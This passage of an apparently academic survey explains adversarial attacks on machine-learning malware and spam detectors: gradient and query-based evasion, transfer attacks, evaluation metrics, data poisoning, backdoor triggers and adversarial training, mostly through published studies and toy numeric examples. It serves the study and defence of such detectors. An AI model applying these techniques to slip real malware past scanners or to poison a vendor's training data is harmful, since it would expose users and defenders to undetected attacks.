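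Even where the detector's score has a slope, following it can lead the attacker into a region that contains no real files. These models learn how likely each label is for a given input but not how common such inputs are, so the attacker can't tell from the score when this has happened. If the attacker is using a surrogate, it may classify the final point as benign while the real detector classifies it as malicious, because neither model had samples in that region to make them agree.

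Biggio and colleagues answer this with a second term in the objective:

minimize ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h).

The sum runs over n benign samples and roughly estimates how densely they lie around x. The kernel k shrinks as x moves away from a sample, h sets how quickly it shrinks, and λ sets the weight of the whole term. In the experiment on PDF files, k is exp(−d/h) with h = 10, where d is the number of keywords by which two files differ. A benign file that differs from x by 10 keywords contributes 0.37, and one that differs by 50 contributes 0.007.

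The mimicry term pulls the input towards known benign samples. This gives the attack a direction to follow where the score is flat, and steers it to places where the surrogate is more reliable. However, the route is less direct, so the attack can need more changes to reach the same score. In an example with handwritten digits, a linear SVM had to tell 3s from 7s. Without the mimicry term, the score of a "3" fell quickly, but the altered image hardly resembled a "7". With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, and the result looked like a mixture of the two digits.

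### The PDF experiment

Biggio and colleagues then attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. They used 500 malicious files from the Contagio collection and 500 benign files from the web. They split the files at random into equal training and test sets, and averaged the results over five splits. As features, they used the keyword counts described earlier, about 100 per split, and capped each count at 100.

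Embedded objects are hard to remove from a PDF without corrupting the file but easy to add, so the experiment allowed the attacker only to increase keyword counts. The distance between two files was the total difference in their keyword counts, so the budget was the number of keywords the attacker could add. The experiment raised the budget from 0 to 50 and measured the share of malicious files that each detector missed, with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.5%. At a budget of 0, this share is the ordinary false negative rate.

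The perfect-knowledge attacker had the trained detector. The limited-knowledge attacker knew the features and the type of classifier but not the weights or the training data. This attacker used the real detector to label 100 other files, a fifth as many as in the real training set, and trained a surrogate on them.

With perfect knowledge and no mimicry term, the attack almost always got past the linear SVM after adding as few as 5 to 10 keywords. Changing C, the parameter that controls how heavily training penalises errors, made no difference. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword that was the strongest evidence of a benign file, and moved to the next if the first reached its cap. The SVM with the RBF kernel was harder to evade. The neural network seemed much more robust than either, because the attack stopped after a few steps on most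 malicious files.

Adding the mimicry term, with λ = 500, made the attack on the linear SVM less effective, since the detour used up part of the budget. Against the RBF SVM with γ = 1, it raised the evasion rate significantly, and the improvement was even clearer against the neural network. The network had therefore appeared robust largely because the first attack, which followed the gradient alone, missed changes within the budget that would have had the files labelled benign.

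Limited knowledge hindered the attacker little. Without mimicry, attacks developed on the surrogate model succeeded only slightly less often than those developed on the real one. However, this attacker still knew a lot about the detector. The surrogate's 100 files came from the same collections as the detector's training data, and the attacker knew which keywords the detector counted. An attacker who had to guess the features would presumably succeed less often. The experiment is also small, with about 250 malicious files in each test set. It measures success on feature vectors, on the argument that building a PDF with the desired counts is straightforward.

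### Evasion with less knowledge

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a later and widely used attack of the same design. Vassilev and colleagues describe it as gradient descent on a loss function with a projection into the permitted set at every iteration, under either the L2 or the L∞ distance. The L∞ projection is simple because it treats each feature separately. With a budget of 0.02 and steps of 0.008, the third step would move a feature 0.024 from its original value, so the projection reduces the change to 0.02. PGD ends where a single gradient-sign step of size 0.02 would on a linear score, but it does better on a curved score because it recomputes the gradient at every step. It therefore still assumes that the attacker has access to the gradient of some model.

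An attacker without the model can estimate the gradient from the detector's answers. If the detector reports its score, the attacker can raise feature i by a small amount s and compute

(g(x + s·eᵢ) − g(x)) / s,

where eᵢ stands for a change of 1 in feature i alone. For 1,000 features, one such estimate of the full gradient takes 1,001 queries, and the attacker needs a new one after every step. Much of the research on black-box attacks is about getting by with fewer. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries in total.

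Other query attacks do not use a gradient. A genetic algorithm makes several altered versions of a file, submits them, keeps those with the lowest scores, and combines and changes them to make the next generation. This also works on decision trees, whose scores have no useful gradient. An attacker who has stolen such a model still searches it with queries, but can run them offline, where the defender can't count them.

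Many detectors return only a label, so the attacker can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters already worked under this restriction. For images, the Boundary Attack starts with a picture that the classifier gets wrong and moves it as close as possible to the original image. It does this in random steps along the boundary between the labels, rejecting any step that makes the classifier label the picture correctly. *REPLICANT* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and error, for the label-only setting. The program learns a general policy for how to modify malware and when to query the target, then reuses it on new samples and new detectors. Its average success rate against seven Android malware detectors was 78.8%, a relative improvement of 20.9% to 39.2% over earlier attacks, which implies that those attacks succeeded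 in roughly 57% to 65% of cases.

Queries can be slow, and they can reveal the attacker. A defender can store every file the detector flags and also flag later files that closely resemble one of them. This method, called a stateful defence, targets attackers who submit one variant after another.

A transfer attack avoids most queries to the real detector because the attacker builds an adversarial example against a surrogate first and then tries it on the target. Some attackers train the surrogate on the target's answers, as in the PDF experiment, while others train several models without querying the target. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity both influence whether the example transfers.

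Shared features also matter for malware. *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested an attacker who had full knowledge of one detector but did not know the internal structure or training data of the others. The attacker ranked the known detector's features with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. A feature ranked high if its contribution varied widely between files and pushed many of them towards "malicious". The attacker then altered the highest-ranked features. The attack reduced the detection rates of four machine-learning detectors by 91.75% on average, and examples transferred best between detectors whose highest-ranked features overlapped. This overlap fits the explanation by non-robust features, although detectors with overlapping features probably resemble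 each other in other ways too.

### Is the white-box attacker realistic?

White-box tests assume that the attacker has the full details of the detector, which hardly anyone outside an antivirus company has. Vassilev and colleagues concede that this is a very strong assumption, but say the main reason to make it is to test a system against the worst case and evaluate possible defences. A black-box result depends on how many queries the attacker could make and how good the surrogate was, and a later attacker may have more queries or a better surrogate. If a detector withstands a strong attacker who knows everything about it, its owner doesn't have to rely on keeping the design secret.

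Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, measured how much secrecy can protect a detector. They built a three-layer detector like those that commercial products seem to use. It compares a file with 236 signatures, then scores it with decision trees that use static features, then runs it in an emulator and uses a neural network to classify its behaviour. They altered the same 700 malware samples for each of four attackers. The first knew nothing about the system and worked on a surrogate, the second knew the signatures, the third knew the decision trees, and the fourth knew both.

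In the most robust version of the system, the signatures alone stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker did not know them and about 25% when the attacker did. The attacks added content from harmless programs, and some of that content happened to match a signature. An attacker who knew the signatures avoided it. A black-box test would therefore have overstated how well the signatures protect against an attacker who knows them.

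Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues point out that vendors often install signatures, and sometimes static models, on customers' own machines, where an attacker can try to extract them. They call full knowledge of the whole system "potentially unrealistic" but consider partial knowledge plausible, especially when the static layers run locally and the behavioural analysis runs in the cloud.

The worst-case argument is limited by the quality of the attack, because a white-box test can prove that a detector has a weakness but not that it has none. The neural network in the PDF experiment withstood an attacker with perfect knowledge until Biggio and colleagues added the mimicry term to the attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same pattern in research on defences. One group circumvented 13 published defences by designing a new attack for each, and another broke several that had worked mainly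 by hiding the gradient.

### Counting evasions

An attack's success rate, such as the 500 out of 945 in the earlier example, excludes files that the detector already missed. It also shouldn't count altered files that no longer do harm as successes. Published figures often use another denominator or include broken files. Suppose a scanner catches 180 of 200 malicious files. An attacker alters those 180, and 108 get through, but 18 of the 108 no longer run. That leaves 90 working evasions. Suppose the attacker also sends all 180 altered files to two other scanners, and 120 files still work and get past at least one of the three scanners.

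| What the rate counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Working evasions among files first caught | 90 / 180 | 50% |
| All evasions among files first caught, including broken files | 108 / 180 | 60% |
| Working evasions plus the files missed from the start, among all files | (90 + 20) / 200 | 55% |
| Working evasions among working files that beat at least one scanner | 90 / 120 | 75% |

Microsoft used the bottom row's calculation in a 2020 evasion competition. In *Against All Odds*, Quiring, Pirch and colleagues (2020) describe the contest, which they won as defenders. Every defence had to catch at least 90% of ordinary malware with at most 1% false positives. Five attackers then tried to get 50 malware samples past three defences, seeing only the label for each file they submitted. The organisers kept the altered files that beat at least one defence and still worked, and ranked each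 defence by the share of these files that got past it. The winning defence let through 23%, the next 58%, and the baseline, a decision-tree model using the EMBER features, 94%.

The 23% evasion rate against the winning defence is an average across five attackers. One team got all 50 malware samples past it by hiding the malicious part of each program from static analysis, while the other attackers did much worse. For an owner who expects a single competent attacker, the 50 out of 50 is the more relevant figure.

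Files that a detector missed from the start can distort results in the same way. In an example from Sun and colleagues, 39 of the 67 antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged an Android app before they altered it, and 33 did so afterwards. This means 34 products missed the altered app, but 28 had already missed the original, so the alteration reduced detections by only six out of 39, or 15%.

A single success rate also doesn't show how much the attacker had to change. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of Windows malware detectors, therefore uses the detection rate at a given budget ε. This is the share of altered malicious files within distance ε of their originals that the detector still flags. The distance is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of byte insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one file into the other. A detector whose detection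 rate falls slowly as ε grows is more robust than one that fails after a few hundred bytes.

For black-box attacks, the number of queries also matters because a success after 20 queries is a greater threat than one after 20,000. The most successful team in the Microsoft competition used 741 queries, about 15 per malware sample. Quiring and colleagues attribute this small number to the team first testing its files on its own local models. A query count therefore excludes any testing the attacker does locally, which the defender cannot see.

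Attackers can also try several methods on each file and use whichever works. If two attacks each succeed on 40% of files, together they may succeed on 40% to 80%, depending on how much the two sets overlap. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues count a file as evasive if any of their attacks succeeds on it, which gives a better idea of the risk than an average over attacks.

### Malware detectors in 2025 and 2026

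*EXE-Bench* is the broadest recent comparison. It covers 30 static detectors, all trained on the same roughly 600,000 Windows files from 2017 and earlier. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues attacked the detectors with altered versions of 5,000 programs. Some attacks overwrote part of a file's header, and others inserted up to several megabytes of new content. Each attack could use at most 500 queries. Their robustness score is the area under the curve of detection rate against budget, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The F1 score in the table combines precision and the true positive rate on unaltered files, and also has a maximum of 1.

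| Detector | What it reads | F1 score | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER GBDT | Features chosen by experts | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| BBDNN | The first 100 KB of raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| MalConv | The first 2 MB of raw bytes | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| NGramConv | The first 500 KB of raw bytes | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| ResNet18 | The file converted to a greyscale picture | 0.97 | 0.01 |

All five detectors have excellent F1 scores on ordinary files, but those scores don't predict which detectors will fail under attack. EMBER GBDT, a set of decision trees, and MalConv, a neural network, have the same F1 score but differ greatly in robustness. Even the weakest attacks in the benchmark defeated ResNet18.

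There is reason for some caution about the two high scores. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues suggest that BBDNN did well partly because much of the inserted content lay beyond the first 100 KB of the file, which is all it reads. That protects it from this kind of attack but not necessarily from one that works within the first 100 KB. The score also gives most of its weight to very large changes, so a detector could fail badly against small ones and still score well. If the largest alteration is 5 MB, for example, all budgets up to 100 KB make up only 2% of the area.

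Results for the same type of detector also vary widely from one attack to another. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) collects figures from earlier studies. In one of them, an attack based on reinforcement learning evaded a GBDT model in 74.4% of cases, MalConv in 97.7% and commercial antivirus products in 48.3%. Another attack evaded GBDT in 68.64% of cases but MalConv in only 13.32%. The studies used different data and settings, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, with this much variation, it is hard to call the decision trees robust based on a score of 0.80, which holds only for the attacks in that benchmark.

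Mathematical guarantees have not solved the problem either. A certified detector comes with a proof that no alteration below a certain size can change the label it gives a file. It typically classifies many randomly altered copies or separate pieces of the file and takes a majority vote. In EXE-Bench, the certified versions of BBDNN had robustness scores between 0.45 and 0.62, all below the ordinary version's 0.79. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues attacked the certified detectors only by transfer, because direct attacks would have taken too much computing power, so the true scores could be lower still. They suspect that inserting pieces of harmless programs turns many of the votes to "harmless". This doesn't contradict the proofs, which cover only alterations below the certified size.

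Another approach limits what the attacker can gain by adding content. In a monotonic detector, raising a feature can never lower the score, so the attack on the PDF detectors would have failed, because it only added keywords. Monotonic models generally detect less malware, so Quiring and colleagues combined one with other components in their winning defence. Monotonicity does not protect against an attacker who can hide or remove suspicious features, as the 50 successful samples showed. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) extends the idea by adding a preprocessing step before the monotonic function and learning from example attacks what attackers can change.

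Adversarial training is the main alternative, but it is slow for malware. EXE-Bench leaves it out because the fastest published method took 5.7 days to make three passes over fewer than 300,000 files. *REPLICANT* uses its own attack for adversarial training and reports that the resulting detectors resist a wider range of attacks than detectors trained with earlier methods. Some detectors in use have no such protection. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how standard techniques fooled Magika, a neural network that Google uses in production and whose developers never claimed it was robust to attack.

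Commercial products combine several methods, so one weak component does not necessarily make the product weak. In the three-layer system of Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, robustness depended on how often the fast static layer's verdict was final. The most robust version ran a file in the emulator unless an earlier layer had flagged it as malicious, which took at least four seconds per file on average. Faster versions accepted a file without running it if the static layer classified it as benign with high confidence. One of them still caught about 96% of ordinary malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. But an attacker could defeat it by evading the static layer alone, and its behavioural layer, trained on far fewer files, stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it.

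These results probably overstate the robustness of the whole system. Emulating a file takes about eight seconds, so an attack whose 500 queries all reached the emulator would take more than an hour per sample. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues therefore attacked the first two layers and tested whether the results transferred to the complete detector. They did not try to evade the behavioural layer directly, because they found no stable public tools for it.

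## How evasion differs from poisoning

An evasion attack does not change the trained detector or the score it gives any particular file. The attacker succeeds by submitting a different file. A poisoning attack changes what the model learns, so the finished detector can mislabel even a file that nobody has altered.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish poisoning, which happens during training, from evasion, which happens during deployment. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training samples. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters directly, for example by sending false updates to a model that many computers train together. An attacker may also tamper with the training algorithm's code.

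| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | After training | Before or during training |
| What the attacker must reach | The input that the detector will examine | Training data, labels, training code or weights |
| Which inputs get a wrong label | Those that the attacker alters | Anything from one chosen file to most inputs, altered or not |
| How long the effect lasts | Until the owner changes the detector so that it catches the altered input | Until the owner trains a model without the poison |

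An evasive file may keep evading detection for months, but the attacker usually has to find a new perturbation for the next malicious file. A poisoned detector keeps making errors even if the attacker does nothing more. If the owner leaves the poisoned samples in the training data, the next version will learn from them too.

Unlike evasion, poisoning does not require control over the model's inputs once the model is in use, as *MetaPoison* (2020) points out. For example, someone who wants a scanner to block a competitor's program cannot alter the copies that customers download, but might be able to get misleading samples into the scanner's training data.

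### One malicious file, two attacks

Suppose a detector represents each file by a single number and assigns it to the class with the nearer mean. The 80 benign training samples have a mean of 0 and the malicious ones a mean of 10. The boundary lies halfway between them, at 5, and the score is g(x) = x − 5. The attacker's file is at 6, so it scores 1 and the detector catches it.

An evader lowers the malicious file's number from 6 to 4.9, a perturbation of −1.1. The new score is −0.1, so the detector labels the file benign. The boundary is still at 5, and the detector still detects every other malicious file above it.

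A poisoner leaves the file alone and adds 20 samples with the value 12, labelled benign, to the training data. The benign class now has 100 samples with a mean of (80 × 0 + 20 × 12) / 100 = 2.4. When the owner retrains, the boundary moves to (2.4 + 10) / 2 = 6.2. The unchanged file at 6 now scores −0.2 and passes.

The detector also misses every other malicious file between 5 and 6.2. If the values in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the share of malware it misses rises from 0.6% to 2.9%. The false positive rate falls from 0.6% to 0.1%, so an owner who watched only the false alarms would think the detector had improved.

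Twenty benign-labelled samples at 12 are conspicuous because they lie six standard deviations from the benign mean. The poisoner can use less extreme values but then needs more samples. The boundary moves past 6 only if the benign mean exceeds 2, which requires k samples at value p such that k(p − 2) > 160. That means 17 samples at 12, or 41 at 6, the value of the poisoner's own file. Discarding outliers from the training data therefore forces the poisoner to use more samples but doesn't rule out the attack.

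### A search with training inside it

The evader's problem is the fixed-budget search described earlier, which has one level:

minimize g(x′; θ) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where θ, the trained model's parameters, stays fixed. The poisoner chooses a set of training samples P, and each choice leads to a different model:

maximize A(θ*(P)), where θ*(P) is the θ that minimizes the training loss on D ∪ P.

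Here D is the clean training data and A measures how well the resulting model serves the attacker. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), A is typically the model's loss on untainted data when the attack is meant to cause as many errors as possible. This is a bilevel problem, because the solution of the inner problem (training) enters the outer one (the attack). A poisoner who tries 100 candidate sets therefore has to train 100 models, which takes 100 hours if each training run takes one hour, while an evader who tries 100 candidate changes only has to compute 100 scores.

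In the nearest-mean example, training means computing two averages, so the attacker can write down the result for any P. Most models have no such formula. *Wild Patterns* describes a common shortcut, which relies on the gradient of the training loss being zero at the minimum. The gradient must still be zero after a small change to the poison, and this condition determines how the model's parameters have to move.

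In the same example, the attacker can calculate the effect of changing the poison samples without retraining. The benign mean m minimizes Σ(xᵢ − m)², so Σ(xᵢ − m) = 0. If the attacker raises all 20 poison samples by 1, the sum of the 100 benign-labelled values rises by 20, and m must rise by 20/100 = 0.2 to keep Σ(xᵢ − m) at zero. The boundary then rises by 0.1.

For nonlinear models, the calculation is accurate only for small changes, so the attacker still has to retrain the model repeatedly. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the attacker trains the model on the current poison until the loss reaches a local minimum, uses the trained model to update the poison, and repeats. This takes too much computation for large neural networks, and *Witches' Brew* (2020) notes that attackers have to approximate the bilevel objective. Some attacks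 avoid the bilevel objective and follow a rule of thumb, such as choosing training samples that resemble the target in the model's internal representation.

Poisoning a simple model may not require the two-level search. *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021) raises this possibility for linear classifiers in its subtitle, "Is Bilevel Optimization Really Needed to Poison Linear Classifiers?" The search is unnecessary against the nearest-mean detector, since the best poison is as far to the right as the owner's checks allow. The two-level formulation describes the poisoner's problem exactly, but it doesn't show that every poisoning attack is hard to compute.

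### Kinds of poisoning

Availability poisoning makes a detector worse on inputs in general until its owner can no longer use it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 attack on spam filters in which the training data included spam with long sequences of words from legitimate mail. The filters learned to associate those words with spam and raised more false alarms. Owners can usually detect such an attack because accuracy on ordinary test samples drops sharply.

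Targeted poisoning changes the label of a few chosen inputs, such as the file at 6, and may barely affect the results of ordinary tests. If the attacker controls the labels, the simplest method is to insert several mislabeled samples that resemble the target.

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies samples but does not choose their labels. This restriction is realistic for malware detectors, because anyone can submit a file to a scanning service, but antivirus products label it. In the nearest-mean example, the attacker could write 20 harmless programs with the value 12. Each would be correctly labeled "benign", and the boundary would still move to 6.2. Ruining a model's overall accuracy with clean labels is much harder. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) calls this "a very demanding setting", because the attacker needs a much larger share of the training data than most attackers could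 realistically control.

A backdoor attack trains the model to give a chosen label whenever a trigger pattern is present. Suppose the nearest-mean detector has a second feature that is 0 in every ordinary file. Instead of the samples at 12, the attacker inserts 20 samples at (10, 20), labelled benign, where the 20 is the trigger. The benign mean moves from (0, 0) to (2, 4), and the malicious mean stays at (10, 0).

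For a file (x, 0) without the trigger, the squared distances to the two means are (x − 2)² + 16 and (x − 10)². They are equal at x = 5, so the boundary for ordinary files has not moved, and tests on those files would show no change. For a file (x, 20) with the trigger, the boundary is at x = 15. The attacker's file at x = 6 therefore passes once it carries the trigger, and so does an average malicious file at x = 10.

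Researchers do not always use these names consistently. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* summarises a malware study in which poisoning 15% of the training data made a logistic regression miss over 80% of selected malware, with little effect on other files. The summary describes this as embedding a backdoor. In the terms used here, it is targeted poisoning, because the attack makes the model miss specific types of malware and the summary mentions no trigger added afterwards.

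### Attacks that do both

Backdoors combine the two kinds of attack. According to Vassilev and colleagues, they are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, although an attacker who controls the training code can also plant one. The attacker needs more access but, as *Witches' Brew* notes, does not have to choose the targets in advance. The attacker can use any file to which they can add the trigger.

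A triggered file meets all four conditions for an adversarial example. The poisoned detector catches the original and misses the altered version, the altered version is still malicious, and adding the trigger can satisfy a stated constraint. An ordinary evasive file, such as the one at 4.9, fools a detector that nobody has tampered with, whereas the trigger works only because the attacker's samples were in the training data. On the detector trained without those samples, setting the second feature to 20 adds 400 to both squared distances, so the label stays the same.

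The owner may have no clean detector for comparison. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. A model might have learned from unpoisoned data that some harmless-looking pattern is strong evidence of a benign file, and an attacker who discovered this could use the pattern like a trigger. Someone who examined only the finished model could find it hard to tell whether an attacker had planted the pattern.

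### When the detector learns from the attack

Many detectors keep learning after release, so an input altered to evade detection can later become a training sample. Suppose a spammer adds the word "meeting" to a message to get it past a naive Bayes filter. The word appears in 20% of legitimate messages and in 20 of 1,000 spam messages (2%), so it contributes ln(0.02/0.2), or about −2.3, to the spam score. The message gets through, which is evasion.

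If recipients then mark 200 such messages as spam and the filter learns from them, "meeting" occurs in 220 out of 1,200 spam messages, and its contribution shrinks to about −0.09. The spammer's trick no longer works, but legitimate messages that contain the word also lose 2.2 points of evidence in their favour, and some may end up in the spam folder.

If a filter learns from its own classifications, spam that evades it can also poison it. Suppose "prize" occurs in 200 out of 1,000 spam messages and in 10 out of 1,000 legitimate ones, so it contributes about 3.0 to a message's spam score. If 100 spam messages with this word get through and the filter stores them as legitimate, the contribution falls to about 0.7. Later spam containing "prize" then gets a lower score, even if the spammer adds no innocent words.

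The same message can both evade a spam filter and poison it. It evades the filter when it arrives, and it poisons the filter only if a later training run includes it and the model becomes worse as a result. A spammer who only wanted to get the message through can still damage the filter this way, though it would be odd to call that a poisoning attack.

Vassilev and colleagues report that around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to poison its spam filter, so that it would miss other malicious ones. In another incident, someone submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform to make VirusTotal misclassify that family. Both attacks relied on the system continuing to learn from new samples.

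The harm an evasive file does in training depends heavily on its label. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used automatic generators to make 44,347 altered Windows programs from malware of known families. The altered files evaded a standard EMBER classifier 98.35% of the time. This figure exaggerates the effect of the alterations, because the classifier caught only 42.1% of the original malware and the dataset includes files it had missed even before they were altered.

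The poisoning experiment compares retrained classifiers, so this problem affects it less. When Košťál and Jureček added altered malware labelled as benign, amounting to 0.5% of the training data, the evasion rate against the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. A small number of wrong labels was presumably enough because the altered files share content that ordinary files rarely contain, so the model had little other evidence about whether that content indicated malware.

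Košťál and Jureček assigned the wrong labels themselves, but a labelling service might produce wrong labels on its own. EMBER2024's 30-day wait before labelling a file benign gives antivirus companies time to recognise new malware, but it does not help with a file that all of them still miss. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that files altered to mislead antivirus products can poison detectors trained on those products' labels. With a poisoning budget of only 0.06% per target, the poisoned detectors misclassified 92.08% of the chosen targets on average.

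### Adversarial training

Defenders can put evasive files to good use through adversarial training, which adds them to the training data with their correct labels. In the nearest-mean example, suppose the malicious class also has 80 samples and the defender has collected 20 evasive files at 4.9. The label alone determines which way the boundary moves:

| Label of the 20 files at 4.9 | Benign mean | Malicious mean | Boundary | Result for a malicious file at 4.9 |
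|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of training | 0 | 10 | 5 | Missed |
| Malicious (correct) | 0 | 8.98 | 4.49 | Caught |
| Benign (wrong) | 0.98 | 10 | 5.49 | Missed |

Correct labels move the boundary past the evasive files, but the attacker can respond by moving the next file to 4.4. The lower boundary also roughly doubles the false positive rate, from 0.6% to 1.2%, if benign files again have a standard deviation of 2. Researchers therefore don't just add one batch of files. They generate new adversarial examples against the current model throughout training, which amounts to solving

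minimize over θ: Σ max J(θ, x′, y), with the maximum over all x′ within distance ε of x.

Training a detector to resist evasion is a two-level problem, as poisoning is, but the roles are reversed. The defender chooses the model in the outer problem, and the attacker finds the best perturbation against that model in the inner one. In poisoning, the attacker chooses the training data in the outer problem, and the defender trains the model on it in the inner one.

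Adversarial training changes what the model learns and uses the same kind of altered file as an attack, but it is not poisoning, because the owner does it to make the detector more accurate on altered malware. Whether training samples count as poisoning depends on who selects them and why, as well as on whether their labels are correct. The 20 harmless programs at 12 were correctly labelled and still moved the boundary in the attacker's favour.

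### A study of the same files in both roles

*Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* used the same altered files for evasion and for poisoning. The original files were malware and, from a clean installation of Windows 10, benign programs. Eight combinations of a generator and a target detector, either GBDT or MalConv, produced 39,813 altered malware files meant to look benign and 15,229 altered benign files meant to look malicious.

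In the evasion test, 36% to 93% of the malware files fooled the detector they were made to fool, depending on the generator. For the benign files, the range was 16% to 98%. Neither kind was consistently more successful. One generator that altered only old header fields of the program fooled MalConv with 98% of its benign files but only 56% of its malware.

For the poisoning test, the study trained GBDT models on sets that contained altered files and tested them on 200,000 unaltered files. When the altered files came from one generator at a time, the training sets held at most 2,000 samples. The unpoisoned model detected 62.44% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. After altered files replaced 10% of the training set, the detection rate was between 59.58% and 63.84%. Of the 16 poisoned models, 11 did worse than the unpoisoned one, one did equally well and four did better. The generators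 are hard to rank because the effects are small and the baseline is weak.

A larger test pooled the files from all generators in training sets of up to 30,000 samples. At 10% contamination and a false positive rate of 1%, the model trained with altered benign files detected 83.88% of malware, while the model trained with altered malware detected 86.07% and the model trained with a mixture detected 86.43%. At every false positive rate from 1% to 5%, the altered benign files reduced detection the most, leaving it 0.96 to 2.19 percentage points lower than the altered malware did. The study concludes that benign adversarial examples are better suited to poisoning.

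That conclusion needs some qualification. The altered files apparently kept their true labels, since they replaced ordinary files of one class. For the model's owner, this is close to adversarial training, which is known to slightly reduce accuracy on ordinary files. Testing the models on altered files as well would have shown whether they had become more robust. The study also acknowledges that it poisoned only GBDT models, although most of its generators had worked against MalConv.

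These effects are modest compared with the jump from 26.1% to 92.8% that Košťál and Jureček found with far less poison. The labels probably explain much of the difference, but the two experiments also measured different things. Theirs counted how many altered files got past the models, while the other counted how much ordinary malware the models detected. A model can perform nearly as well as before on ordinary files and still fail on almost all altered ones.

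### What Kearns and Li studied in 1988

*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, by Kearns and Li, studies corrupted training examples, which is poisoning under the definitions that Vassilev and colleagues give. Vassilev and colleagues nevertheless cite its extended abstract (Kearns and Li, 1988) in their history of evasion, where they date the earliest known instances to 1988. In the full version, a learning algorithm requests labelled examples, and each time, with probability β, an adversary may substitute any example at all. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule and the algorithm's current state. But it cannot alter the inputs to the algorithm's final rule, which are all genuine.

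Kearns and Li's main result is a limit on how much corrupted training data any algorithm can tolerate. An algorithm can guarantee an error rate below ε in each class only if β, the fraction of corrupted examples, is below ε/(1 + ε). For example, 90% accuracy requires fewer than about 10% corrupted examples. The limit holds for nearly every interesting class of rules, however much data or computing time the algorithm has.

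The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner. Take ε = 0.1, so the limit is 1/11, and consider four kinds of file, u, v, w and x. In both situations v is malicious and x is benign. In situation A, u is malicious and w is benign, and in situation B these two labels are swapped. In A, 10% of genuine malicious examples are u and 90% are v. The adversary replaces 1/11 of the malicious examples with w, so the learner receives 1/11 u, 9/11 v and 1/11 w.

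In situation B, 10% of genuine malicious examples are w, and the adversary inserts u. The learner again sees 1/11 u, 9/11 v and 1/11 w. The adversary treats the benign examples in the same way, so the learner cannot tell A from B using the data. It misses 10% of the malware in A if it labels u benign, and raises false alarms on 10% of the benign files in B if it labels u malicious. Collecting more examples does not help, because they come in the same proportions.

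The limit is so strict because the adversary can choose the errors. If labels instead flip at random, many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy at any error rate below one half, according to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025). The same paper still cites Kearns and Li for the limit under malicious corruption. Just below the limit, learning is possible but requires a lot of data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to ε/Δ², where Δ is the distance from the limit, so halving the distance quadruples this minimum.

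Kearns and Li also show that, for the finite classes of rules they study, an algorithm can succeed if β is below ε/4, given enough examples, by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. With a target of 90% accuracy, it can tolerate up to 2.5% corruption of any kind, though finding that rule may take impractically long. The guarantee covers the average error over genuine inputs, so a detector can meet it and still miss every copy of one rare file. It is therefore compatible with the damage that Košťál and Jureček caused with 0.5% corruption.

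Learning from only one class is far more fragile. Kearns and Li consider rules that flag an input only if it has every property on a list, which is roughly how a simple signature works. An algorithm that learns such a rule from malicious examples alone can tolerate only a corruption rate below ε/(n − 1), where n is the number of possible properties and ε is the allowed error rate. For 101 properties and a target of 90% accuracy, that is less than one corrupted example in 1,000.

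## Why the altered sample must keep its malicious function

The evader in the nearest-mean example lowered a malicious file's number from 6 to 4.9. In practice, the detector computes that number from the file, so an attacker can change it only by changing the file. After finding an evasive feature vector, the attacker must therefore produce a real file that has those features, runs, and still does the harm.

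There may be no file with the features the attacker needs, or the only one the attacker can build may crash or run without stealing anything. In their PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues changed only feature vectors and did not build the files, because keywords are easy to add to a PDF. Programs are harder to change without breaking them.

### Feature space and problem space

The feature space is the set of all possible feature vectors, and the problem space is the set of real objects, such as files, emails or circuit designs. The feature mapping φ converts an object z into its feature vector x = φ(z). The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) classifies attacks by the space they search. A feature-space attack searches for a vector x + δ with a score g(x + δ) below 0, while a problem-space attack searches for an object z′ with g(φ(z′)) below 0.

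An attacker who has found an evasive vector usually can't run φ backwards to get a file, partly because φ discards information. DREBIN, a widely studied detector of Android malware, records only whether an app contains certain components, such as permissions, web addresses and screens. An app that sends one text message can have the same vector as an app that sends ten thousand. A harmful app may even share its vector with an app that declares the same components but does nothing.

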